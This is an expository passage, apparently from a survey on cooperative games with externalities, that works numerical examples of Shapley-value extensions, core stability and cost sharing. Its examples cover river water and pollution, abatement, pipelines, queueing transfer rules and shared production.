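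Suppose there are four identical countries. Each tonne of emissions that any of them cuts is worth 1 to every country, and cutting q tonnes costs a country q²/2. A country that acts alone cuts 1 tonne, and each member of a coalition of k countries cuts k tonnes. If all four cooperate, each gains 16 at a cost of 8, for a net gain of 8.

| What the other three do after one country leaves | Total cut | Payoff of the country that left |
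|---|---|---|
| They act separately | 4 | 3.5 |
| They keep cooperating | 10 | 9.5 |

The agreement is stable if the others would split up after a country leaves, and unstable otherwise. Here the remaining three have no reason to split up, because each gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and would get the same by leaving the other two. A country can therefore leave with some confidence that the others will stay together.

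The same reasoning applies to the river with three countries. After country 2 leaves, countries 1 and 3 can get 18 in total if they cooperate and 8 if they do not. Country 2's claim to 2 therefore depends on what its neighbours would want to do, unlike the combined claims in the river with four countries.

### Divisions that avoid the question

When all the countries on one side of a border form a coalition, its value does not depend on how the countries on the other side are grouped. Downstream countries cannot affect those upstream. Upstream countries can use all their own inflow and have no partner below the border, so they release nothing.

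van den Brink and colleagues use this to extend their family of divisions, in which the two sides of every border split the gain from cooperating in proportion to their weights. These divisions depend only on the values of the two sides, so satiation causes no ambiguity. With equal weights, country 1 receives 8 plus a third of the gain of 24 at its border, and country 3 receives a third of the gain of 23 at its own. The division is (16, 8.3, 7.7).

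This gives country 2 much more than its value under either expectation, because the formula rewards it for connecting its neighbours, as if nothing could pass without its consent. Putting all the weight on country 2 would give the division (8, 24, 0), although countries 1 and 3 can together secure 18 without it. Van den Brink and colleagues therefore guarantee stability only against coalitions of neighbouring countries.

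| Division | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | In the non-cooperative core | In the cooperative core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream incremental | 8 | 1 | 23 | yes | no |
| Countries 1 and 2 receive their cooperative values | 8 | 2 | 22 | yes | yes |
| Equal weights | 16 | 8.3 | 7.7 | yes | yes |
| All the weight on country 2 | 8 | 24 | 0 | no | no |
| Upstream incremental | 32 | 0 | 0 | yes | no |

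They also allow for rivers with several springs. When they wrote, it was an open question whether the downstream incremental division always remains in the non-cooperative core on such rivers.

### Extending the Shapley value

Macho-Stadler and colleagues review more than six ways to extend the Shapley value to partition functions, all of which give the ordinary Shapley value when there are no externalities. Most first reduce the partition function to one number per coalition and then apply Shapley's formula.

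The externality-free value, which Pham Do and Norde proposed in 2007, uses only the value that a coalition has when all its outsiders act separately. The average approach uses a weighted average over all groupings. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, who developed it in 2007, give each grouping of the outsiders the weight

(t₁ − 1)! × (t₂ − 1)! × … / (n − s)!

where t₁, t₂, … are the sizes of the outsiders' groups, n is the number of agents and s is the size of the coalition. Two outsiders are separate with weight 1/2 and together with weight 1/2. For three outsiders, the weight is 1/6 if all are separate, 1/6 for each of the three ways to form a pair, and 1/3 if all are together.

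These weights are the probabilities of each grouping when the outsiders enter a room one by one and each is equally likely to sit alone or to join any one of the people already there. The second to arrive sits alone with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/3. In the river with inflows of 33, 4, 5 and 35, country 2 has a value of 250 under one of the five groupings, which has weight 1/6, and 240 under the others, so its average is 240 + 10/6 = 241.7.

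In the river with three countries, the extensions differ only in the value they assign to country 2 on its own, v(2). This is 0 for the externality-free value and 1, halfway between 0 and 2, for the average approach. Country 2's share is

v(2)/3 + (9 − 8)/6 + (0 − 0)/6 + (32 − 18)/3 = 4.83 + v(2)/3

The terms are country 2's contributions when it arrives first, second after country 1, second after country 3, and last. Each extra unit of v(2) reduces the payoffs of countries 1 and 3 by one-sixth of a unit each, because they add less when they join country 2. A third extension, by McQuillin, uses only a coalition's value when all the countries outside it cooperate with one another.

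| Extension | v(2) | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 0 | 17.8 | 4.8 | 9.3 |
| Average approach | 1 | 17.7 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Outsiders always together | 2 | 17.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 |

All three divisions are in the cooperative core. Choosing between them moves at most 0.67 to country 2, out of a total of 32. Choosing the Shapley value instead of the downstream incremental division matters far more, since it more than doubles country 1's share and raises it well above the first-game limit of 8.

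### Separate outsiders or an average?

In *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, de Clippel and Serrano (2007) justify the externality-free value by dividing the effect of an agent leaving a coalition into two parts. The first is the agent's own contribution, which the coalition loses when the agent leaves and stays alone. The second is an externality, because the coalition's value may change again if the agent then joins another group. They require that an agent's payoff depend only on the first part. The externality-free value is the only one that meets this requirement and two standard conditions, that the agents' names do not matter and that the payoffs add up to the total.

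In the river example, country 2 has a value of 2 when countries 1 and 3 cooperate. This value does not affect what country 1 or country 3 contributes to any coalition, so their payoffs cannot depend on it. The three payoffs must add up to 32, so country 2's payoff cannot depend on that value either.

The same argument shows a weakness of the value, since it ignores most of the partition function. De Clippel and Serrano treat it as a reference point for measuring how much an agent may gain or lose through externalities, and do not recommend it as the final division. If an agent's payoff must also never fall when all its contributions rise, including the effects of joining other groups, its payoff must lie within certain limits. For country 2 these are 4.83 and 5.5, the payoffs in the first and last rows of the table. With three agents, the limits depend only on how unequal the externalities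 are. If each country gained 2 from cooperation between the other two, the three extensions would all give the same division.

An example from Maskin has this property. Three agents together can produce a public good worth 24, and the pairs can produce 12, 13 and 14. Any single agent gets 9 if the other two cooperate and 0 otherwise. The externality-free value and the average approach both give (7.5, 8, 8.5).

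Supporters of the average approach appeal to a condition called similar influence, which two small games illustrate. In both, three agents have 1 to divide. Agent 1 can also secure 1 alone, in one game only if agents 2 and 3 form a pair, and in the other only if they stay apart. Every other coalition is worth 0.

| Extension | Agent 1 needs the others together | Agent 1 needs the others apart |
|---|---|---|
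| Myerson (1977) | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) |
| Externality-free | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
| Average approach | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) | (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |

In both games, agents 2 and 3 decide whether agent 1 can secure anything, so the similar influence condition says they should receive the same payoff in both. Among rules that treat outsiders symmetrically, are linear and give nothing to agents who never affect any value, only the average approach meets this condition. Myerson's rule, the first extension, gives agents 2 and 3 nothing in one game and everything in the other.

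Whether the condition is convincing depends on whether acting separately is the normal state of affairs. If it is, agent 1 already has something in the second game and loses it only if agents 2 and 3 form a pair, while in the first game agent 1 has nothing until they do. This is a reason to treat the games differently, but it doesn't apply if one sees a pair and two separate agents as equally likely starting points.

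de Clippel and Serrano also object to linearity, which the average approach requires. They consider it easier to justify a restriction on which numbers may affect a payoff than a restriction on the form of the formula. Without linearity, their other conditions allow many rules, including ones that are not averages at all.

### Balanced contributions

Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025), in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, support the average approach without using linearity. They start from Myerson's 1980 result that the Shapley value is the only rule that divides the whole total so that agent i gains as much from agent j's presence as j gains from i's.

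With externalities, it is not obvious how to define the game without agent j, because j may still affect the others after leaving the negotiations. Casajus and colleagues assume that j either stays alone or joins one of the outsiders, with each option equally likely.

If country 3 drops out of the river negotiations, country 1's value is still 8. Country 2's value is 1, because country 3 is equally likely to stay alone or make a deal with country 1. Countries 1 and 2 have a value of 9 together, which leaves no gain to split, so they receive 8 and 1. If country 2 drops out instead, countries 1 and 3 have values of 8 and 0 alone and 18 together. They split the gain of 10 equally and receive 13 and 5.

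| | Payoff under the average approach | Payoff without the other | Gain from the other's presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 2, with and without country 3 | 5.17 | 1 | 4.17 |
| Country 3, with and without country 2 | 9.17 | 5 | 4.17 |

The gains are also equal for the other two pairs. Casajus and colleagues proved that, with their definition of a game without an agent, only the average approach always balances the gains and divides the whole total.

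They obtained the same value from two consistency properties, which require that the others' payoffs stay the same when one agent takes its payoff and leaves. In one of them, a coalition may still cooperate with the departed agent, but must pay it what it would receive in a game between only that agent and the coalition's members. Suppose country 3 leaves with its payoff of 9.17. Country 1 can obtain 18 with country 3 and must pay it 5, which leaves 13. Country 2 can obtain 0 with country 3, which would receive −0.5 in a game between the two, so country 2 is left with 0.5. Countries 1 and 2 together have the remaining 32 − 9.17 = 22.83, which is 9.33 more than the sum of what each can get separately. Splitting this gain equally gives 17.67 to country 1 and 5.17 to country 2, the same payoffs as before.

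However, de Clippel and Serrano had already noted that balanced contributions lead to the externality-free value if a departing agent always stays alone. Without country 3, countries 1 and 2 would then receive 8.5 and 0.5. Country 2's gain from country 3's presence would be 4.83 − 0.5 = 4.33, and country 3's gain from country 2's presence would be 9.33 − 5 = 4.33. Both values therefore balance the gains, and the choice between them depends on where a departing agent is assumed to go.

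Casajus and colleagues take their assumption from earlier work on the potential, a single number for each game that falls by an agent's payoff when that agent leaves. The assumption has an advantage for river problems, because a country that leaves the negotiations is still on the river. Country 3, for example, is still at the mouth, and country 1 can still sell it water.

But giving each option an equal chance ignores what the countries want. Countries 1 and 3 gain 10 by cooperating after country 2 leaves, so country 2 has good reason to expect that they will and that it will get 2 instead of the average of 1. With a value of 2, the Shapley formula gives country 2 a payoff of 5.5, the upper limit that de Clippel and Serrano derived.

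## Sharing the costs of a polluted river

A country that takes water from a river leaves less for its neighbours downstream, but each litre that reaches them is as useful as before. In all four problems, outsiders change what a coalition can do but not what it gains from doing it, which Atay and Trudeau call a feasibility externality. Pollution is a direct externality, because the countries downstream can do everything they could do before, but their payoffs are lower whatever they do.

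Van der Laan and Moes (2012), in *Transboundary Externalities and Property Rights*, cite measurements by Sigman, who found pollution more than 40% higher just upstream of international borders than at control stations. They blame the lack of clear property rights, since every country claims the stretch of river on its own territory. Some countries have nevertheless reached agreements, such as the one between Switzerland, Germany, France and the Netherlands to reduce the salt that a French potash mine discharged into the Rhine.

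### Why cooperation lowers pollution

In the model of van der Laan and Moes, country i chooses how much to pollute, pᵢ. It benefits from the activity that causes the pollution, and suffers harm from its own pollution and everything that arrives from upstream:

uᵢ = bᵢ(pᵢ) − cᵢ(p₁ + … + pᵢ)

Each additional unit of pollution brings less benefit and does more harm than the one before. Suppose two countries each have a benefit of 20p − p²/2 and harm of q²/2, where p is the pollution the country emits and q is the total pollution in its water. Without an agreement, country 1 pollutes until the harm it would suffer from another unit equals the benefit, and country 2 then does the same.

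| | No agreement | Best joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution by country 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Pollution by country 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Total pollution | 15 | 12 |
| Payoff of country 1 | 100 | 64 |
| Payoff of country 2 | −25 | 56 |
| Total payoff | 75 | 120 |

Under the best plan, country 1 pollutes less because its activity has to be worth the harm it causes in both countries. Country 2 pollutes more because its water arrives cleaner.

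Country 2's increase can never cancel out country 1's reduction. With or without the plan, country 2 pollutes until another unit would do it as much harm as good. If total pollution had not fallen, another unit would harm country 2 at least as much as before, so country 2 would not pollute more. But then the total would have fallen, because country 1 pollutes less. Van der Laan and Moes proved that cooperation lowers total pollution for any number of countries. In their two-country example, it falls by about a fifth, as it does here.

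### A right to pollute or a right to clean water

Country 1 loses 36 under the best plan, so it will not agree without compensation unless country 2 has a right to clean water. According to the Coase theorem, countries that can bargain without cost will agree on the efficient plan whoever has the rights, and the rights determine only who pays whom.

If country 1 has the right to pollute, it can secure 100 and country 2 can secure −25. Country 2 then pays country 1 between 36 and 81. If country 2 has the right to clean water, it can forbid all pollution upstream and secure 100, which leaves country 1 with 0. Country 1 then pays country 2 between 44 and 64.

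These rights correspond to territorial sovereignty and territorial integrity, the two legal doctrines on water quantity. Van der Laan and Moes derive a division from each. Under sovereignty, every group made up of the first countries on the river receives exactly what it could achieve by ignoring the harm further downstream. Under integrity, every group made up of the last countries receives exactly what it could achieve if the water reached it clean.

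| Division | Country 1 | Country 2 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | 100 | 20 | country 2 pays 36 |
| Equal weights | 60 | 60 | country 1 pays 4 |
| Integrity | 20 | 100 | country 1 pays 44 |

The sovereignty division is again the downstream incremental division, and it is the only efficient division in which no country's payoff depends on the countries downstream of it. The integrity division is the only efficient division in which no country's payoff depends on the countries upstream of it.

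The sovereignty division never leaves a country worse off than it would be without an agreement, but its payoffs can be negative. If pollution did twice as much harm in country 2, the division would be (100, −25). Country 2 would still accept, because it would get −100 without an agreement. The integrity division never gives a negative payoff, but country 1 gets 20 here instead of the 100 it could get by refusing to cooperate, so it will accept only if someone can enforce country 2's right.

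The two countries each claim 100 but have only 120 to share. At any border, the two sides' claims exceed the total available, because neither claim includes the harm that the upstream side does to the downstream side. The two sides therefore split a loss in proportion to their weights, rather than a gain as with water quantity, so a country with a larger weight receives less. Van der Laan and Moes interpret the weights as the countries' responsibilities for keeping the river clean.

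The upstream incremental division is not possible here because the payoff that downstream countries can secure by themselves depends on how much upstream countries pollute.

### Paying for abatement

Steinmann and Winkler (2015), in *Sharing a River with Downstream Externalities*, treat each country's emissions as given and let the country choose how much to abate. Emissions enter the river below the country that causes them, so they harm only the countries downstream. A country that considers only its own costs abates nothing.

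Suppose countries 1 and 2 each emit 10 units, and abating x units costs x²/2. Each unit that flows into country 2 from upstream does harm worth 2 there, and each unit that flows into country 3 does harm worth 4 there. Country 3's own emissions flow out to sea and harm nobody. Without abatement, the harm is 20 in country 2 and 80 in country 3.

Under the best plan, each country abates until another unit would cost as much as the harm it prevents. Country 1's emissions pass both other countries and do harm worth 6 per unit, so it abates 6 units. Country 2 abates 4. Abatement costs 18 + 8 = 26, the remaining harm is 8 + 40 = 48, and the total cost falls from 100 to 74.

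Steinmann and Winkler divide this cost using the same two limits as in the problem of sharing water quantity. A coalition should pay at most the cost it would bear if outsiders abated nothing, and at least the cost it would bear if they emitted nothing.

| Coalition | Least it should pay (outsiders emit nothing) | Most it should pay (outsiders abate nothing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
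| 3 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 and 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 and 3 | 32 | 72 |
| 2 and 3 | 32 | 92 |
| All three | 74 | 74 |

Only the downstream incremental division meets both limits for every coalition. The two limits are again equal for every group made up of the first countries on the river. Country 1 must therefore pay 0, countries 1 and 2 together 18, and all three together 74, which gives (0, 18, 56). Country 1 spends 18 on abatement, and the countries harmed by its pollution reimburse exactly that amount, 2 from country 2 and 16 from country 3, so it makes no profit.

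This is the same division as for water quantity, but it was harder to prove that it meets the limits, because a unit of abatement benefits every country downstream, while a unit of water benefits only the country that consumes it. The proof uses the fact that a country adds less to a coalition's cost if the coalition also has members further downstream, who benefit from its abatement. For example, country 2 adds 18 to the cost of country 1 alone but only 2 to the cost of countries 1 and 3 together. Since the division charges country 2 18, countries 1 and 3 pay 56, less than their limit of 72.

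### When the other countries keep cooperating

The upper limits assume that the outsiders act separately. If the outsiders cooperate with each other, they abate some pollution for their own benefit, which also helps other countries. For example, if countries 1 and 2 cooperate, country 1 abates 2 units, and country 3's cost falls from 80 to 72 although country 3 has done nothing.

The same problem arose when countries could have enough water, but in that case it could affect only a coalition with outsiders both upstream and downstream. With pollution, cooperation upstream can help any country downstream, including the last one on the river.

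Steinmann and Winkler assume separate outsiders because a division that meets the upper limits is then certain to exist. But the assumption is doubtful in the example. If country 2 leaves, countries 1 and 3 together pay 72 if they cooperate and 80 if they do not, so they have good reason to keep cooperating. Country 1 then abates 4 units for country 3's sake, and country 2 suffers harm of only 12. That is less than the 18 it pays under the downstream incremental division, so country 2 would rather leave.

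The result still holds if the river is already polluted at its source, if it breaks down part of the pollution along the way, or if emissions also harm the country that causes them. The model also applies to floods, with floodwater in place of emissions. Abatement then means letting water flood designated land, which protects everyone downstream. Countries may also build levees that protect only themselves.

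### Who should bear the harm?

Atay and Trudeau point out that, with direct externalities, someone has to decide which coalition's value should include the harm that one group does to another. The possible answers lead to different games.

The simplest case is a river with fixed cleaning costs, which Ni and Wang studied in 2007. Suppose it costs 12 to clean the stretch in country 1, 6 in country 2 and 9 in country 3. Under one of their rules, each country pays for its own stretch, which gives (12, 6, 9). The other splits the cost of each stretch equally among the country where it lies and all the countries upstream, which gives (18, 6, 3). According to Steinmann and Winkler, both rules are Shapley values, but of different games. Under the second rule, the river is like a runway on which the country furthest upstream uses every segment.

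In the river problem with abatement, Steinmann and Winkler's upper limits assign harm to whoever suffers it. Two alternatives are to charge the polluters or whoever arrives last. If the polluters pay, a coalition bears the harm its emissions do anywhere, but none of the harm outsiders do to it. If the last to arrive pay, a coalition bears the harm from outsiders, who were there first, and also compensates them for the harm it does to them.

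| Coalition | Cost if polluters pay | Cost if the last to arrive pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 32 | 44 |
| 3 | 0 | 72 |
| 1 and 2 | 74 | 74 |
| 1 and 3 | 42 | 82 |
| 2 and 3 | 32 | 92 |
| All three | 74 | 74 |

If polluters pay, country 1 abates 6 units even when it acts alone, at a cost of 18, and pays 24 for the harm done by the 4 units it still emits. Country 2 pays 8 + 24 = 32. The countries gain nothing more by cooperating, because each already pays for all the harm it causes. The only division in the core is (42, 32, 0), which the integrity doctrine also gives for this river. Country 1 pays 42 under one view of who should bear the harm and nothing under another, though the countries emit the same amounts in both cases.

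If the three countries have equal weights, as in the compromise of van der Laan and Moes, they pay (14, 41.3, 18.7). Country 2 pays more than under either doctrine because it is the polluter at one border and the victim at the other, and has to accept a loss at both.

Atay and Trudeau advise defining the optimistic and pessimistic games consistently, so that what a coalition does in one game can be combined with what the outsiders do in the other. The two limits in the abatement model are not consistent. Country 3's lower limit of 0 is based on countries 1 and 2 emitting nothing, while the upper limit of 18 for countries 1 and 2 is based on them emitting 18 of their 20 units. Neither limit includes the harm those units do in country 3, so the limits add up to only 18, below the total cost of 74. As a result, a division can meet every lower limit without meeting every upper limit. For example,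 (42, 32, 0) charges country 1 more than its upper limit of 0.

Charging the last to arrive avoids this. The first to arrive then pay exactly the lower limits, and the cost of any coalition arriving first plus the cost of the others arriving last is always at least 74. Every division that meets the optimistic limits therefore also meets the pessimistic ones. But these limits are wide enough to allow both (0, 18, 56) and (42, 32, 0), so they do not settle who has the right to pollute or the right to clean water.

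Charging polluters gives a single answer here only because each unit of pollution does the same harm. In the first example, each added unit does more harm than the one before. Under the best plan, 12 units do harm worth 72 in country 2, and 4 of those units come from country 1. Country 1's share of the harm is 8 if its units count as the first in the water, 40 if they count as the last, and 24 if all units count equally.

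### Harm along a pipeline

*The pipeline externalities problem* (Trudeau and Rosenthal, 2025) raises the same question for users along a pipeline who consume a good that flows from a single source. Each additional unit is worth less to a user, and the harm done by the flow through each section never falls as that flow increases. The direction of responsibility is the reverse of that in a polluted river, because a user far from the source needs flow through every section on the way and so contributes to the harm along the whole route.

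To limit this harm together, the users consume less than they would if they ignored it, and some have to cut back more than others. Trudeau and Rosenthal define optimistic and pessimistic games for this problem and describe a set of allocations in the core that divide the harm at each location among the users downstream of it. One is based on average damage and another on marginal damage.

Suppose two users draw 4 and 8 units through a section where the flow does harm worth 72, as in the river example. If they pay the average harm of 6 per unit, they pay 24 and 48. The last unit does harm worth about 12. If they paid that much for every unit, they would pay 144 in total, twice the actual harm, and would have to get the difference back in some way.

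Neither way of dividing the harm necessarily compensates a user who has given up more consumption than the others. The Shapley value of the optimistic game takes this sacrifice into account, and Trudeau and Rosenthal show that this value is in the core. Their model includes as special cases Ambec and Sprumont's river and a problem in which several people share a production technology.

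## Queues and shared production

Outsiders in a queue affect a coalition only by taking places it could have used, whereas pollution harms the countries downstream whatever they do. An early place, like a unit of river water, is worth more to some people than to others, so the order of choice affects the total cost as well as the shares.

### Three jobs and one machine

Suppose a machine does one job per period, and agents 1, 2 and 3 have one job each. Waiting costs them 3, 2 and 1 per period, respectively, including the period in which the machine does their job. The order 1, 2, 3 has the lowest total cost, 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If agents 1 and 2 swapped places, for example, agent 2 would save 2 but agent 1 would lose 3.

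| Coalition | Cost if it goes first | Cost if it goes last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 7 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |

Agents 1 and 3, for instance, pay 3 + 2 = 5 if they take the first two periods and 6 + 3 = 9 if they take the last two. The externality is negative, so the game in which a coalition goes first is optimistic and the game in which it goes last is pessimistic.

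The two games are not dual. If agent 3 goes first, she incurs a cost of 1 and the other two then incur 12, for a total of 13 instead of 10. Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami (2019) note in *Recent developments in the queueing problem* that the Shapley value in bankruptcy is the same whether a coalition or the outsiders have priority, but in a queue the choice leads to rules with very different properties.

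### Two rules for compensating those who wait

In the first game, an agent on her own expects to go first, so the three agents expect costs of 3, 2 and 1. When two agents form a coalition, one has to wait for the other, and the total cost is lower if the agent with the lower waiting cost waits. Each pair therefore adds the lower of its two waiting costs, which the Shapley value splits equally between them. In the last game, an agent on her own expects to wait for both of the others, at a cost of 9, 6 or 3. When two agents cooperate, one no longer has to wait for the other, so the pair saves the higher of its two waiting costs and splits the saving.

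| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First game: cost alone | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Pair 1 and 2 adds 2 | +1 | +1 | – |
| Pair 1 and 3 adds 1 | +0.5 | – | +0.5 |
| Pair 2 and 3 adds 1 | – | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| **Shapley value** | **4.5** | **3.5** | **2** |
| Last game: cost alone | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Pair 1 and 2 saves 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | – |
| Pair 1 and 3 saves 3 | −1.5 | – | −1.5 |
| Pair 2 and 3 saves 2 | – | −1 | −1 |
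| **Shapley value** | **6** | **3.5** | **0.5** |

The first division is the minimal transfer rule, which Maniquet (2003) derived in *A characterization of the Shapley value in queueing problems* by assuming that a coalition goes before the outsiders. The second is the maximal transfer rule, which Chun proposed in 2006 on the assumption that a coalition goes after them. Both rules put the jobs in the same order and differ only in the payments. Under the minimal rule, each agent pays every later agent half of that later agent's waiting cost, so agent 1 pays 1 to agent 2 and 0.5 to agent 3. Under the maximal rule, each agent pays half of her own waiting cost to every later agent, so agent 1 pays 1.5 to each of the others.

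Chun and colleagues explain the two amounts by supposing that only agents 1 and 2 are waiting. Agent 2 would then be just as happy to go second and receive 1 as to go first and pay 1. For agent 1, the corresponding amount is 1.5. A payment between 1 and 1.5 is therefore natural, and the two rules give the ends of this range.

If every coalition must pay at least its cost of going first, agent 1 pays between 3 and 6, agent 2 between 2 and 5, and agent 3 between 1 and 3. The ranges are wider if every coalition must pay at most its cost of going last, with agent 1 paying between 3 and 9, agent 2 between 1 and 6, and agent 3 between −2 and 3. The minimal rule charges each agent the midpoint of her first range, and the maximal rule charges her the midpoint of her second.

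The minimal rule meets both sets of bounds, which Atay and Trudeau count in its favour. The maximal rule charges agent 3 only 0.5, although she would pay 1 if nobody else were there, so she gains from the others' presence. This gain can be large. If agent 1's waiting cost were 30 instead of 3, the maximal rule would charge (60, −10, −13), so agents 2 and 3 would earn money by joining the queue. The minimal rule would charge (31.5, 3.5, 2). One can still defend the maximal rule if everyone has an equal right to the first place, since those who give it up are then selling something agent 1 values highly.

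### Which costs should matter to whom

As with runways and rivers, the rules differ in an independence condition. Chun and colleagues report that each rule follows from efficiency, payments that add up to zero, equal treatment of people with equal waiting costs, and one such condition. For the minimal rule, the condition is that a rise in one person's waiting cost doesn't affect anyone behind her, and for the maximal rule, it is that a fall doesn't affect anyone ahead of her.

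The same argument led to the equal split of runway segments. Under the first condition, agent 3 must pay what she would pay if everyone's waiting cost were 1. The total would then be 6, so she pays 2. Agent 2 must pay what she would pay if agent 1's waiting cost were also 2. The total would then be 9. Agent 3 would still pay 2, leaving 3.5 each for agents 1 and 2, so agent 2 pays 3.5. Agent 1 pays the remaining 4.5 of the actual total.

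Under the second condition, the argument starts with agent 1, at the front of the queue. If everyone's waiting cost were 3, the total would be 18, so agent 1 pays a third of that, 6. If agents 2 and 3 both had a waiting cost of 2, the total would be 13 and they would split the remaining 7 equally, so agent 2 pays 3.5. Agent 3 pays the rest of the actual total, which is 0.5.

Neither rule prevents envy. Under the minimal rule, agent 3 would prefer agent 2's place and the 0.5 that comes with it, because she would pay 1.5 instead of 2. Under the maximal rule, agent 1 would prefer agent 2's place, because she would pay 5.5 instead of 6.

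Both rules also let agents gain by lying about their waiting costs if no one else knows them. Under the minimal rule, agent 3 could claim a waiting cost of 1.9, keep her place and receive 1.9 instead of 1. Under the maximal rule, agent 1 could claim 2.1 and pay 2.1 instead of 3.

Another rule solves both problems. With three people, the first pays the third an amount equal to the second's waiting cost. Agent 1 pays 2 to agent 3, and the division is (5, 4, 1). A person's claim affects her own payment only if it changes her place, and lying to change places never helps. If agent 2 claimed more than 3 to go first, for example, she would have to pay 3 to the last person, and her cost would rise from 4 to 5. This is the three-person case of a rule that Suijs introduced in 1996 and Mitra in 2001. However, agent 2's waiting cost affects both agents 1 and 3, so the rule violates both independence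 conditions. Chun proved that with three or more people, no rule whose payments add up to zero can prevent envy while meeting either condition.

Chun and Heo (2007), in *Queueing Problems with Two Parallel Servers*, extended both transfer rules to two machines and found that two people served at the same time can receive different amounts. If four people have waiting costs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the last two wait together, but the minimal rule gives the third person 1.17 and the fourth 0.5. These amounts include a payment of 0.17 from the third to the fourth, because the third would move up if someone in front left and the fourth would not.

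### Production in which each unit costs more than the last

People who share a production facility also choose how much to consume, and their choices affect what the others pay. In an example from Atay and Trudeau, the first unit costs 0 to produce, the second 1, the third 2, and so on. Agent 1 values its first unit at 6 and its second at 3. Agent 2 values its first two units at 12 and 6, and agent 3 values its first three at 12, 8 and 4. Any further units are worth nothing.

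The best plan is to produce five units, one for agent 1 and two for each of the others. They are worth 44 and cost 10, so the total gain is 34. A sixth unit would cost 5 and be worth only 4.

| Coalition | Chooses last, worst case | Chooses last, best case | Chooses first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| 3 | 11 | 13 | 21 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| 1 and 3 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
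| 2 and 3 | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| All three | 34 | 34 | 34 |

If agent 1 chooses first, she buys two units for 0 and 1 and gains 6 + 2 = 8. If she chooses last, her gain depends on how the others break a tie, so the last game needs two versions. Agents 2 and 3 gain 32 whether they buy four units or five, because the fifth costs 4 and is worth exactly 4 to agent 3. If they buy four, agent 1 can buy one for 4 and gain 2, but if they buy five, she pays 5 and gains 1.

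The first and last games are not dual here either. When agent 1 chooses first, she buys a second unit that is worth only 3 to her, ignoring that this raises costs for those who buy later. She gains 8 and the others gain 24, for a total of 32 instead of 34.

The Shapley value is (4.5, 13, 16.5) for the first game and (5.2, 12.7, 16.2) for the last game in its worst-case version. The assumption about the order matters less here than in the queue, where changing it moved 1.5 of a total cost of 10 from agent 3 to agent 1.

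In the alpha game, outsiders may act against their own interest to hurt a coalition. Every coalition smaller than the grand coalition has a value of 0 here, because the outsiders could buy so many units that the next one would cost more than it is worth to anyone in the coalition.

### Production in which each unit costs less than the last

Now suppose the first four units cost 14, 9, 7 and 3, and every further unit costs 1. The agents value the units as before. The externality is positive because earlier buyers pay for the expensive units. The best plan is to produce all seven units that anyone wants, which are worth 51 and cost 36, for a total gain of 15.

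| Coalition | Chooses first | Chooses last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 8 |
| All three | 15 | 15 |

No agent would buy anything alone. Agents 2 and 3 would together buy five units, which are worth 42 and cost 34. If agent 1 waits for them to buy, she can then buy two units for 1 each and gain 7. Neither agent 2 nor agent 3 can gain by waiting alone, because the other two agents would buy nothing.

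If no agent may receive more than she would gain by choosing last, the three together can receive at most 7 + 0 + 0 = 7. The total gain is 15, so no division satisfies every upper bound. The lower bounds from the first game require only that nobody receives less than 0 and that agents 2 and 3 together receive at least 8, so (5, 5, 5) is in that game's core.

Some coalitions can do better than by choosing last. In an earlier version of their paper, Atay and Trudeau show that agents 2 and 3 can gain more than 8 if agent 3 buys before agent 1 and agent 2 buys after agent 1.

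| Step | Units | Cost | Worth to the buyer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 buys first | 3 | 14 + 9 + 7 = 30 | 24 | −6 |
| Agent 1 buys next | 2 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Agent 2 buys last | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 18 | 16 |

Agents 2 and 3 together gain 16 − 6 = 10. Agent 3 accepts a loss because her purchase makes the fourth unit cheap enough for agent 1, who pays 3 for it. If agents 2 and 3 had bought all their units before agent 1, they would have paid that 3 themselves. Agent 1 gains 5 instead of the 7 she would have gained by buying last, and the pair gains the difference of 2.

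The same trick helps agents 1 and 2 even more. If they both wait, agent 3 buys nothing and they gain nothing. But if agent 1 buys one unit at a loss of 8, agent 3 finds it worthwhile to buy three. Agent 2 can then buy two units for 1 each and gain 16, so the pair has a net gain of 8.

Unlike in the runway problem, the agents here can decide not to buy. If agents 1, 2 and 3 needed exactly two, two and three units whatever the price, the seven units would cost 36 in any order, and the first and last games would be dual. Under the Shapley value of either game, the agents would pay (10.7, 10.7, 14.7). But agent 1's units are worth only 9 to her, so she would refuse to pay 10.7 if she could.

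### Queues in which agents can buy machines

A queue can also have a positive externality. In *Queueing games with an endogenous number of machines*, Atay and Trudeau (2022) let a coalition buy any number of machines, each at the same price. Outsiders no longer take places that the coalition could have used, since it can always buy its own machine. The coalition can also use free periods on machines that the outsiders have bought.

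The queue of three agents with waiting costs of 3, 2 and 1 shows how the price of a machine affects the core. The table includes waiting and machine costs when a coalition chooses first.

| Coalition | Machine costs 2 | Machine costs 3 | Machine costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
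| All three | 11 | 13 | 14 |
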